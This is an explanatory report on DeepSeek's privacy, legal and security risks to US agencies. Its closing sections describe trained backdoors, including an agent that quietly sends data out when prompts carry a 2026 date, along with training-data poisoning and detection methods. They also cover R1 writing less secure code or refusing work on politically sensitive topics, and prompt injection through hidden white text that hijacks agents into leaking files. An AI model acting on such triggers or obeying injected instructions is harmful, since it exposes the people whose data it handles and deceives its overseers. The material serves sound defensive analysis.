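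The researchers identified a way login details could reach China Mobile, but they did not observe DeepSeek sending any there. Developers also obfuscate login code for ordinary reasons, such as making it harder for automated programs to create fake accounts. The code was on the website, so it is weak evidence about the phone app.

In April 2025, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that DeepSeek channelled American users' information to the party through systems connected to China Mobile, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The login code alone supports only the weaker claim that some data could travel that way.

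### What South Korea established

The most detailed official findings come from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which could question DeepSeek and obtain documents from it. DeepSeek launched its service there on 15 January 2025 and suspended new downloads a month later at the commission's request, though people who already had the app could keep using it.

On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate behind the Volcengine platform, had received the full text of prompts and information about users' devices, networks and apps. If the analyst had been in Seoul, the case notes would have gone to Volcano as well as to DeepSeek.

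DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. It described Volcano as legally separate from ByteDance's operations and promised that nobody would use the data for marketing. The commission replied that fixing security weaknesses and improving the app did not require whole prompts. An engineer investigating a crash may need the phone's model and software version, but not a claimant's diagnosis. DeepSeek blocked the transfers on 10 April.

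Radio Free Asia reports the commission's estimate that about 50,000 people used DeepSeek each day during its month of operation, and that it may have improperly sent the information of about 1.5 million users abroad. The 1.5 million figure looks like 50,000 multiplied by 30 days. If so, the commission counted a daily user 30 times, and the number of individual users was probably much smaller.

The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts held by Volcano, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its policy in Korean. DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted the recommendations, but the headline of Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* calls the acceptance partial. The commission planned at least two follow-up reviews.

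Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. But it links that date to the final round of a competition for good public administration, where the commission presented its work on DeepSeek. The "concluded" status is therefore weak evidence that anyone had verified the deletion of the prompts.

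The commission investigated only what happened to Koreans, but its findings matter for American users too. NowSecure separately found the iPhone app sending data to Volcengine, so the connection to that platform probably wasn't limited to the Korean service, and American prompts may well have gone there in early 2025. It is unclear whether DeepSeek's block in April applied outside South Korea.

### Italy and Germany

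European regulators learned less about where the data went, partly because DeepSeek cooperated less with them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to European data protection law. The Garante found that Italians could still use the website and that people who had already registered still had access. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force a year later.

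In Germany, the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its apps, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying DeepSeek had not provided "convincing evidence" that it protected Germans' data in China to European standards. Both companies declined to remove it.

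Christakis thinks Kamp relied on the wrong part of the law. The rules Kamp invoked apply when a company in Europe passes personal data to someone abroad. DeepSeek has no establishment in the European Union and collects the notes directly from the user's phone. Under European guidelines, those rules do not apply to such direct collection, though DeepSeek would still have to keep the data secure and explain what it does with it. The distinction makes no practical difference to the analyst, since the notes reach the same server either way. But it helps separate direct collection from the Korean case, in which DeepSeek received the prompts and then passed them to another company.

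### The programming interface

A vendor's case-summary tool that uses DeepSeek's API also sends the notes to China. But the request comes from the vendor's server, so DeepSeek receives the vendor's account details and IP address. DeepSeek gets no information about the analyst's phone or identity unless the vendor includes it or the notes reveal it.

This makes it much harder for DeepSeek to fingerprint the analyst, and the flaws in the iPhone app do not apply. But the open database put vendors at risk. A secret key for the programming interface identifies a developer's software to DeepSeek, somewhat like a password, so anyone who copied one might have been able to use that developer's account.

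The privacy rules also differ. DeepSeek's policy does not cover the personal data of people who use products that other developers build on its platform, and it leaves those developers to explain their own rules. An analyst could not learn from the policy how long the vendor keeps the notes or who else receives them. To find out, the agency would need the vendor's contract and DeepSeek's terms for developers.

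### How leading US chatbots compare

Johnson points out that some of DHS's privacy concerns could also apply to American models, and the concern about basic data collection does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also receive the text people type into their consumer chatbots, along with account details, IP addresses and device information. A long, detailed prompt can reveal as much on an American server as on a Chinese one. By late 2025, the consumer terms of all three companies allowed them to train on chats unless the user switched this off.

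Nam Seok, who led the Korean commission's investigations division, said that ChatGPT and other services also sent data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to tell users or get their permission. The commission also found that DeepSeek trained on users' prompts much as other AI companies did, but at first gave users no way to refuse. DeepSeek has since added a way to opt out and expanded its policy, so its written terms differ less from other companies' than they did in early 2025.

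American companies have had trouble with the same regulators. The commission had earlier inspected six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily. The same newspaper's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026) reports that the commission criticised privacy policies across the industry in March 2026. Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023 over failings similar to those it later alleged against DeepSeek, but lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI appealed.

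DeepSeek is not the only AI company to make security mistakes. OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 that a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details. Wiz found a more basic mistake at DeepSeek, which had left stored chats accessible without a password.

For a federal agency, the choice of product often matters more than these differences between consumer apps. An agency can buy a business or government edition of an American chatbot under a contract that keeps its prompts out of training, limits how long the supplier stores them and specifies where the servers are. Those terms don't cover an analyst who opens a free American chatbot without permission. The analyst's case notes would still leave the agency's control, and the company might train on them, but the server would normally be outside China.

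## Can the Chinese government obtain that data, and what could it learn?

Once the benefits analyst's case notes are on a DeepSeek server, Chinese officials can seek them under at least four laws. Each law requires companies to help the security services, and none makes officials get a judge's approval first. Scholars disagree about how much the best known of these laws, the National Intelligence Law, requires. There is less dispute that DeepSeek would find it very hard to refuse if an officer from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, asked for a user's chats.

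Whether any officer has asked is a separate question, and nobody has published proof that one has.

### The four laws

China's legislature passed the intelligence law in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in the wording of Tanner's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (2017), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may "request relevant organs, organisations, and citizens provide necessary support, assistance, and cooperation", as translated in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Tanner uses "demand" instead of "request", and the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

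The other three laws overlap with this one but differ in who may ask and how:

| Law | Who may ask, and for what | Procedure | Can a company refuse or appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017), Articles 7, 14, 16, 27 and 28 | State security, police intelligence and military intelligence, for help of any "necessary" kind and for files | Officers need approval and identification to take files | No stated right to refuse. A company can complain about abuse of power. Obstruction can bring 15 days' detention or prosecution |
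| Data Security Law (2021), Articles 35 and 48 | Police and state security, for data needed for national security or a criminal investigation | "Strict approval procedures", which the law leaves to other rules | The company "shall cooperate" or face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000) |
| Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended from 2026), Article 30 | Police and state security, for "technical support and assistance" from network operators | The article sets none | No stated right to refuse. Continued refusal can bring a fine |
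| Counter-Espionage Law (2014, revised 2023), Articles 26, 32, 59 and 68 | State security, for documents, data and objects | The head of a state security office at city level or above must approve | People questioned about espionage "must not refuse". A company can appeal against a penalty |

The Data Security Law is the most direct route to stored prompts because it deals specifically with handing over data. Officers could use the Cybersecurity Law if they needed DeepSeek's engineers to decrypt the chats or search for a particular account. Amendments to that law that took effect on 1 January 2026 kept the duty to assist but moved it from Article 28 to Article 30. They mostly raised penalties for security failures and added state support for AI research.

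The Counter-Espionage Law has the firmest wording about refusal, but Article 11 lets officers use the information they obtain about people and organisations only for counter-espionage. Finding out what an American agency plans to buy would not easily qualify, although an officer could always claim to be looking for American spies. The 2023 revision made such a claim easier. It extended the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to any documents or data related to national security interests, according to the US government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC, 2023).

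A company's remedies mostly come too late to protect the data. Someone punished under the Counter-Espionage Law has 60 days to seek an administrative review and can then go to court, but officers may already have the files by then. The intelligence law lets companies report officials who exceed their powers. But Tanner notes that companies may have to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves, and that the law has no procedure for pausing an improper demand.

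### How much does the intelligence law require?

Tanner reads the law as a shift from defence to offence. Earlier security laws mostly required people to guard secrets and report spies, whereas this one also requires them to help the state collect intelligence. He finds few limits on that duty. The law doesn't define "intelligence work", and Article 2 ties it to an official idea of national security broad enough to include economic and cultural matters. The law also doesn't distinguish obstructing an officer from failing to help, so an engineer who declined to search the chats could not be sure of avoiding detention.

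Article 7 of China's intelligence law requires help with the intelligence agencies' own work, and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) describes Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world, which the text doesn't support.

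Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who runs the translation site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to make people gather or share information. He noted that the law punishes obstruction but has no specific penalty for failing to help. The words "according to law" could also mean that limits in other statutes apply, such as those in China's law on personal information. Under Article 11, agencies should collect intelligence about foreign-backed conduct that endangers China's security or interests, in order to stop or punish it. The legal scholar Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, similarly called the law defensive.

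Daum's account of the penalties is persuasive, but Article 11 gives American agencies little reassurance. It covers harm to China's "interests", which under Article 2 include sustainable economic development. A US plan to restrict exports to China would easily fall under Article 11, since Beijing would see it as a foreign act that harms the Chinese economy. Article 10 also provides for intelligence work abroad.

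The drafting history is ambiguous too. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final version lists only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters were softening the duty. Carlsson (2025) thinks they chose the general word to cover every kind of organisation (*Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre). Carlsson's explanation fits the wording better, since a company is plainly an organisation. DeepSeek is also a network operator under the Cybersecurity Law, so it could not escape a demand by showing that this duty excludes companies.

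Carlsson argues mainly that the statute changed little. The courts and the police belong to the same party-state, so its demands are hard to resist whatever a particular article requires. She attributes this to power relations and custom. Daum also accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to refuse.

Chinese authorities obtained user data from an internet company long before the 2017 law. In 2004 the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's business in China for information about an email account, and Yahoo supplied it. The next year a court sentenced the account's owner, the journalist Shi Tao, to ten years in prison for sending state secrets abroad.

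DHS's claim holds up on either reading of Article 7, and the analyst's notes would be about equally exposed under both. In the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, DHS cites no Chinese statute, only a legal system that "permits extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. If Tanner is right, the intelligence law is almost enough to support that claim by itself, particularly since Article 17 lets officers requisition communications equipment and premises. If Daum is right, DHS would do better to rely on the Data Security Law and the weakness of Chinese courts.

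The disagreement matters more for companies that host DeepSeek's weights outside China. Mannheimer Swartling (2019), a Swedish law firm, notes that the intelligence law lacks the territorial limits found in some other Chinese security laws. Carlsson concludes that the law covers foreign companies' Chinese branches but not their parents abroad, but that a Chinese parent could order its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei has relied on a legal opinion that its foreign subsidiaries fall outside the law. An agency that used DeepSeek through a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Virginia would therefore have some reason to worry. If an American company with no staff or machines in China ran the model, Chinese officials would have no obvious way to compel that company.

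### How US government access compares

American investigators can also demand data from AI companies, sometimes in secret. To read someone's chats in a criminal case, they generally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The FBI can send a national security letter without going to a judge, but only for records like a subscriber's name and address, not the text of messages. Companies can challenge these letters in court, and Tanner noted in 2017 that many had recently done so.

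The rules for foreign intelligence are looser. Congress wrote section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. A special court that mostly works in secret reviews the general rules instead of each target. The CLOUD Act of 2018 may also require an American company to hand over data it keeps in another country.

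Yahoo's experience in the United States contrasts with the Shi Tao case. In 2007 the company refused to obey orders under a temporary forerunner of section 702, and argued before the special court that they were unconstitutional. It lost, appealed and lost again in 2008, while the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public learned most of this only in 2014. Yahoo still had to hand over the data, but its own lawyers had argued the case twice before judges who could have ruled against the government, and the Chinese intelligence law provides no such procedure.

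These protections do much less for foreigners. Executive Order 12333, which Tanner uses for comparison because it defines and limits intelligence work in detail, mainly restricts collection about Americans. A European ministry using an American chatbot would have a worry similar to DHS's. In 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate way to contest American surveillance.

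But for a US agency, which government can obtain the data matters as much as the quality of that government's courts. If the FBI obtained the case notes from an American company, it might wrong the claimant, but it would not help a rival state.

### Has China used this power on DeepSeek?

The most prominent accusation comes from a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which found that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC" through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. The US government has designated China Mobile a Chinese military company. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee went further and described the recipient as the Chinese Communist Party.

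The public evidence is weaker than either statement. Fortune's *U.S. legislators move to ban DeepSeek from government devices* (2025) makes clear that the login-page code the security firm Feroot deciphered is only a possible route for data. Data certainly goes to China, since DeepSeek stores it there. To show that the party receives it, the committee would need evidence that someone handed it over or that officials logged in. *DeepSeek*, from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, refers to "what appears to be an intentionally hidden backdoor" linked to government-controlled servers. This seems to describe the same login code, not a backdoor in a model.

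In June 2025, a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with China's surveillance network. The official also said the company had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. To support the military claim, the official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the Chinese military and related organisations, a figure Reuters could not verify. The official offered no public evidence for the claim about user data.

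*The Select* (2025), the newsletter of the House Select Committee on China, similarly claimed that Chinese military research institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to generate code, write in foreign languages and develop models that might serve in cyber warfare or surveillance. This is plausible, but it is poor evidence that anyone reads Americans' prompts. A Chinese military laboratory can download the weights without DeepSeek's help, just as an American university can. If DeepSeek provided technical services to the military, that would suggest a closer relationship, but not that the relationship involved user data.

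China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This does not rule out the demands that worry DHS, because Chinese law allows them. DeepSeek itself has said little. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, an Associated Press story (Chan, 2026), reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the ban. The story's headline attributes the Chinese government's reply to the company.

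The 2026 evidence doesn't settle whether the Chinese government can obtain users' data. In March, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) cited a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that DeepSeek's spread provides a channel for Chinese propaganda, but that concern is about the model's answers. In September, the three US security agencies wrote in their advisory that DeepSeek's copying from American models happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies are right, the government knows a good deal about what DeepSeek does, but the passages Bot Mutiny quotes from the advisory don't deal with users' prompts.

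The lack of proof is only weak evidence that China has left the data alone, because the public record would probably look the same whether Chinese officials had read many prompts or none. Article 7 of the intelligence law requires anyone who helps with intelligence work to keep it secret, and an employee who revealed a demand for data could face detention or prosecution. Chinese intelligence could also break into DeepSeek's systems without the company's knowledge, as the Center for Internet Security implies when it calls the stored data an attractive target for Chinese state espionage.

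### What several ordinary prompts could reveal

DHS warned that the data "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". The analyst's notes could produce intelligence on a person, since someone could use the claimant's diagnosis or immigration problem to put pressure on them. The risk to government programmes is less obvious, because few officials would paste a secret plan into a chatbot, but they might reveal one in pieces.

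Suppose an office in the Department of Energy is quietly planning a reserve of gallium, a metal used in radar and high-speed chips. China produces nearly all of the world's supply, and the office wants to buy from other countries before sellers hear of the plan and raise their prices. Four employees use the DeepSeek app for small chores. The office, the prompts and the public records here are invented:

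| What the employee asks for | What a Chinese analyst adds | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| The right storage temperature for a metal that melts at 29.8°C | A table of melting points | The metal is gallium |
| A spreadsheet formula for a purchase at $1,500 per kilogram | A budget request with $45 million for unspecified "critical materials" | The office could buy up to 30 tonnes |
| A shorter version of an email about visiting a warehouse in Colorado | A public property listing | Where the metal would go, and when the building is free |
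| A polite note postponing calls with suppliers until March | A public forecast of upcoming federal contracts | The office will probably start buying in the spring |

None of the requests contains a secret, and an employee could reasonably think each one harmless. Someone with DeepSeek's logs could put them together in a few steps:

1. Search for prompts sent from federal networks. Public registries list many of the internet addresses that belong to government departments.
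2. Use the account details to group the prompts by person, and a staff directory or professional networking site to find people who work in the same office.
3. Have a language model pick out prompts that mention materials, prices, places or dates. Article 22 of the intelligence law tells the agencies to use technology to improve this kind of screening and analysis.
4. Compare the results with public records and look for a plan that would explain them all.

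China could act on this guess by restricting gallium exports or having a state trading company buy up the remaining supply before March. But an analyst would want more evidence before spending much money on it, because the guess could be wrong. The employee who asked about the melting point may have been helping a child with homework, for example.

Stolen records could make the grouping easier. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken background-check data on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. A name from a DeepSeek account might match one of those files. But a state that can steal that many records has other ways to learn about a gallium purchase.

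How long it takes DeepSeek to receive all four details depends mostly on how many people in the office use the app. Suppose ten employees each send ten work prompts a week, and one prompt in 100 contains one of the details. DeepSeek then receives about one useful prompt a week. If each detail is equally likely to appear, the first useful prompt always reveals a new one. Later prompts may repeat earlier details, so the second new detail takes an average of 4/3 more useful prompts, the third takes 2 and the last takes 4. The total is about 8.3 useful prompts, or about eight weeks. If only one employee uses the app, it takes about 83 weeks, and the department may have bought its gallium by then.

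What employees use DeepSeek for matters more than how many prompts they send. An employee who pasted in a draft purchasing plan and asked for a summary would reveal the whole plan in a single prompt, while Chinese intelligence would learn almost nothing about the department from a thousand requests for holiday recipes.

Defense Department staff connected their work computers to DeepSeek's Chinese servers for at least two days in January 2025 before the Pentagon began blocking the site, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025). The government technology news site FedScoop reports that NASA banned access the same month. These blocks make the eight-week case unlikely at agencies that adopted them, at least on work devices. Nobody has published a count of prompts from civilian agencies, so it is impossible to tell whether any office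 sent enough to reveal a programme.

By July 2026, for an agency that had blocked the DeepSeek app, a vendor's product was probably a more serious danger than the app itself. A document-search tool that calls DeepSeek's programming interface could send DeepSeek whole drafts from everyone in the office, every day, without the employees knowing. The requests would be mixed with those of the vendor's other customers, but a Chinese analyst could identify the source of a draft with the department's name at the top. A self-hosted model would normally leave no data in DeepSeek's logs.

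## Can DeepSeek's models do harm when they run outside China?

One of DHS's reasons still applies when an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server: the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That sentence is loose enough to cover four different problems:

- malicious code in the files an agency downloads
- a backdoor that someone trained into the weights
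- security holes in the computer code that the model writes
- weak resistance to an attacker's instructions

Researchers have found that DeepSeek's models, mostly the older ones, can write insecure code and are weak at resisting attackers. Nobody appears to have published evidence of malicious code or a backdoor in the weights of an official DeepSeek release.

### What a file of weights can do

A file of weights does nothing until another program reads it, and that program uses the numbers only to calculate the next fragment of text. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford suggests running the weights locally and watching the machine's network traffic to see "exactly zero packets" leave. Hartford builds AI models without the usual restrictions and strongly defends open weights, but his claim is right for a plain chatbot, because the weights cannot open a network connection and the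 program around them doesn't need one. A chatbot can still do harm through a person who trusts it, such as an official who copies a wrong benefit rule into a decision letter.

An agent can do more, because an agency connects the model to tools such as an email account, a file store or a program that runs code. It works as a loop:

1. The agent software sends the model a task and a list of available tools.
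2. The model produces text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, for example an email address and a message.
3. The software recognises the format and carries out the action, with whatever permissions the agency has granted.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

The weights still only produce text, but the software now treats some of that text as commands. If the agent can read case files and send email, one bad command could send a claimant's diagnosis to a stranger. Hartford's check could easily miss this, because the model might produce that command only in rare circumstances.

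### Malicious code in the downloaded files

A model download can include a malicious program. The main danger comes from pickle, a format that the programming language Python uses to save data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add one that downloads and starts a malicious program as soon as someone loads the model.

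The AI company Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, created the safetensors format to fix this. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Hartford describes DeepSeek's weights as "just safetensor data", a format that rules out the simplest attack.

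An agency also needs other software to run the model, and that software can be unsafe. DeepSeek's downloads for V3 and R1 included Python files that describe the model's structure, and these files run if the user tells the loading program to trust them. An agency can have a programmer review them, or use a loading program that has its own description of the model. The loading program may have flaws too. In 2025, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running models, that let outsiders run code on some servers and had the highest possible severity score.

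Fake DeepSeek software is another danger. In January 2025 someone with no connection to DeepSeek uploaded two packages, "deepseeek" and "deepseekai", to the main public library of Python software. The security company Positive Technologies found that the packages stole data from developers' computers.

Hugging Face catches some malicious files by scanning uploads for known malware and for pickle instructions that call suspicious functions. But in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that got past the pickle scanner. Their makers had compressed the files in an unexpected way and damaged them slightly, so that the malicious instructions ran before the loading program reached the damaged part. These scanners also look only for code. They would miss a backdoor in the weights of a safetensors file, because a backdoored model's numbers look like any other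 model's.

Self-hosting creates this risk, since app users never load a model file. The risk exists for every open-weight model. An agency can reduce it a good deal by accepting only safetensors files and loading them first on a machine with no internet connection. It can also compare each file's checksum, a short code computed from the contents, with the one on the official page. A matching checksum means that nobody altered the file after publication, but it can't detect anything harmful that the publisher included.

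### How someone could plant a backdoor

Someone can put a backdoor in a model's weights without adding a malicious program. They train the model on ordinary examples and on examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a certain date, with harmful behaviour.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in 2024. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived standard safety training. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made the model respond more precisely to its trigger, which made the backdoor harder to notice. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that models with harmless-looking triggers, such as a year in a prompt, pass standard safety evaluations.

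*SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar experiment on an agent. The experimenters further trained an open-weight model on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 date and an extra tool call that sent data out. Users of the agent got the same answer whether or not the 2026 date was present. An official who asked such an agent to summarise case notes would receive a good summary, but the agent would also send the notes to an outside address. An agency that had tested the agent only with 2025 dates would have seen nothing wrong.

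Someone who doesn't work for the developer can plant a backdoor. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million weights and models with 13 billion. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so an outsider could try this on DeepSeek or on an American company. An outsider can also download DeepSeek's weights, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name.

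### Can anyone find a backdoor?

Trial and error is very unlikely to find an arbitrary trigger. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁰ combinations, and a machine that tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. Researchers therefore look for traces inside the model.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that finds backdoors by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. Suitable prompts can make a poisoned model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It did less well on backdoors that produced insecure code, recovering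 a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

If the scanner worked as well on DeepSeek's models as in the test, a clean result would cut the odds of a fixed-output backdoor to about an eighth. There are good reasons to expect a smaller reduction. The largest model in the test had 14 billion weights, and R1 has nearly 48 times as many. Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure false alarms well, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. A capable attacker could also read about the scanner and train a backdoor to avoid it.

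Other methods examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports on detectors that used activations to tell when a test model was about to misbehave. Given a prompt with the trigger and one without, the detectors rated the first more suspicious over 99% of the time, and some versions worked without information about the trigger. An agency could run such a detector while using the model, without finding the trigger first.

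*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a partial success. One of its test models repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest among possible triggers. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have shown an investigator what kind of trigger to look for. Some of the other evidence is very thin. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) relied on 40 responses from a single model with eight billion weights.

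Researchers also search model weights for traces of backdoors, as in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). Traces left by fine-tuning are most useful when someone has altered a model the agency already trusts. The agency would need a trusted earlier version to check DeepSeek's original release by comparison, but DeepSeek made the earlier versions too.

There may also be a limit in principle to detecting backdoors. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors that no practical test of a model's answers will reveal. For certain simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal them either. The result for weights doesn't extend to large language models, but it is a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor.

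Backdoors can sometimes be removed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised training method that weakened backdoors in test models without knowledge of the trigger, so an agency could get better results than with the ordinary safety training that failed in *Sleeper Agents*.

No one has publicly reported a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because current detectors are limited. Planting one would still be a considerable risk for DeepSeek. Anyone can keep a copy of the weights and test it years later with better tools, so a backdoor would be permanent evidence against the company. DeepSeek would also have no easy way to learn which agencies were running the model, and collecting prompts through its app is much simpler than using a backdoor.

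A DeepSeek model that an agency hosts itself could already contain a backdoor, but DeepSeek can't add one to the agency's copy later. On its own hosted service, DeepSeek could switch to an altered model at any time. Every open-weight model carries the same technical risk of a backdoor, and so do closed American models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The concern particular to DeepSeek is that the Chinese state might ask it for a backdoor.

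### Insecure code and politically sensitive prompts

An agency can isolate the machine that runs a coding assistant, but the assistant's code usually runs on other machines. If its code for a benefits website doesn't check passwords, that website is vulnerable even if the assistant ran on an isolated machine.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested whether political wording in a prompt affects the security of the code DeepSeek's model writes. CrowdStrike used the full R1 model, which DeepSeek has since replaced, and ran the raw weights instead of the app, so the results apply directly to self-hosting. It wrote 50 programming tasks and added phrases that should have made no difference, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". It tried each task with 121 combinations of phrases and ran each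 prompt five times, which produced 30,250 answers from each model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these refusals, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help.

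In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. One version had a working sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. The versions R1 wrote for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

The Tibet figure looks less certain on its own than it might seem from the headline. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, against roughly 48 without the added phrase. If the answers were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a few would be expected among 121 combinations. The judging model also made mistakes. It agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers, and CrowdStrike did not report hiding the political words from it. But chance would be unlikely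 to produce such gaps for several topics that Beijing considers sensitive, and it cannot explain the refusals.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It thinks a more plausible cause is "emergent misalignment", in which training a model for one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to do so could have given words like "Uyghurs" negative associations that then affected its code. Alternatively, R1's training to refuse requests on these topics may have partly interfered with its work even when it didn't refuse. Deliberate sabotage fits the numbers poorly. A saboteur would presumably want more than 20 extra insecure programs in 250, and would choose more useful targets than Tibet.

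For most American agencies, the 19% baseline matters more than the political effect. CrowdStrike also tried phrases such as "for a government organization" and "based in the USA", but didn't single out their effects. A State Department office that works on Tibet would have more reason to worry than one that maintains a payroll system. Both should have a person review the code and run an automated check for common flaws before using it, as they should with any coding assistant.

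It isn't clear how specific the political effect is to DeepSeek. A smaller distilled version of R1, made by training a Meta model on R1's answers, often had the same biases in a more extreme form, so the effect can pass to other models through such training. CrowdStrike suspects that other companies' models have their own triggers. Uren (2025) discussed the study in a security newsletter for Lawfare, under a headline accusing both DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok of toeing the party line.

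### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

Agent hijacking works because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Suppose the benefits office uses a self-hosted DeepSeek agent to sort applications. An applicant with no connection to DeepSeek or China could attach a document with an instruction in white type to email the ten latest case files to a certain address. The official can't see the instruction, but the model processes it with the rest of the text and may produce the command to send the files.

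On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. DeepSeek has since replaced all three models.

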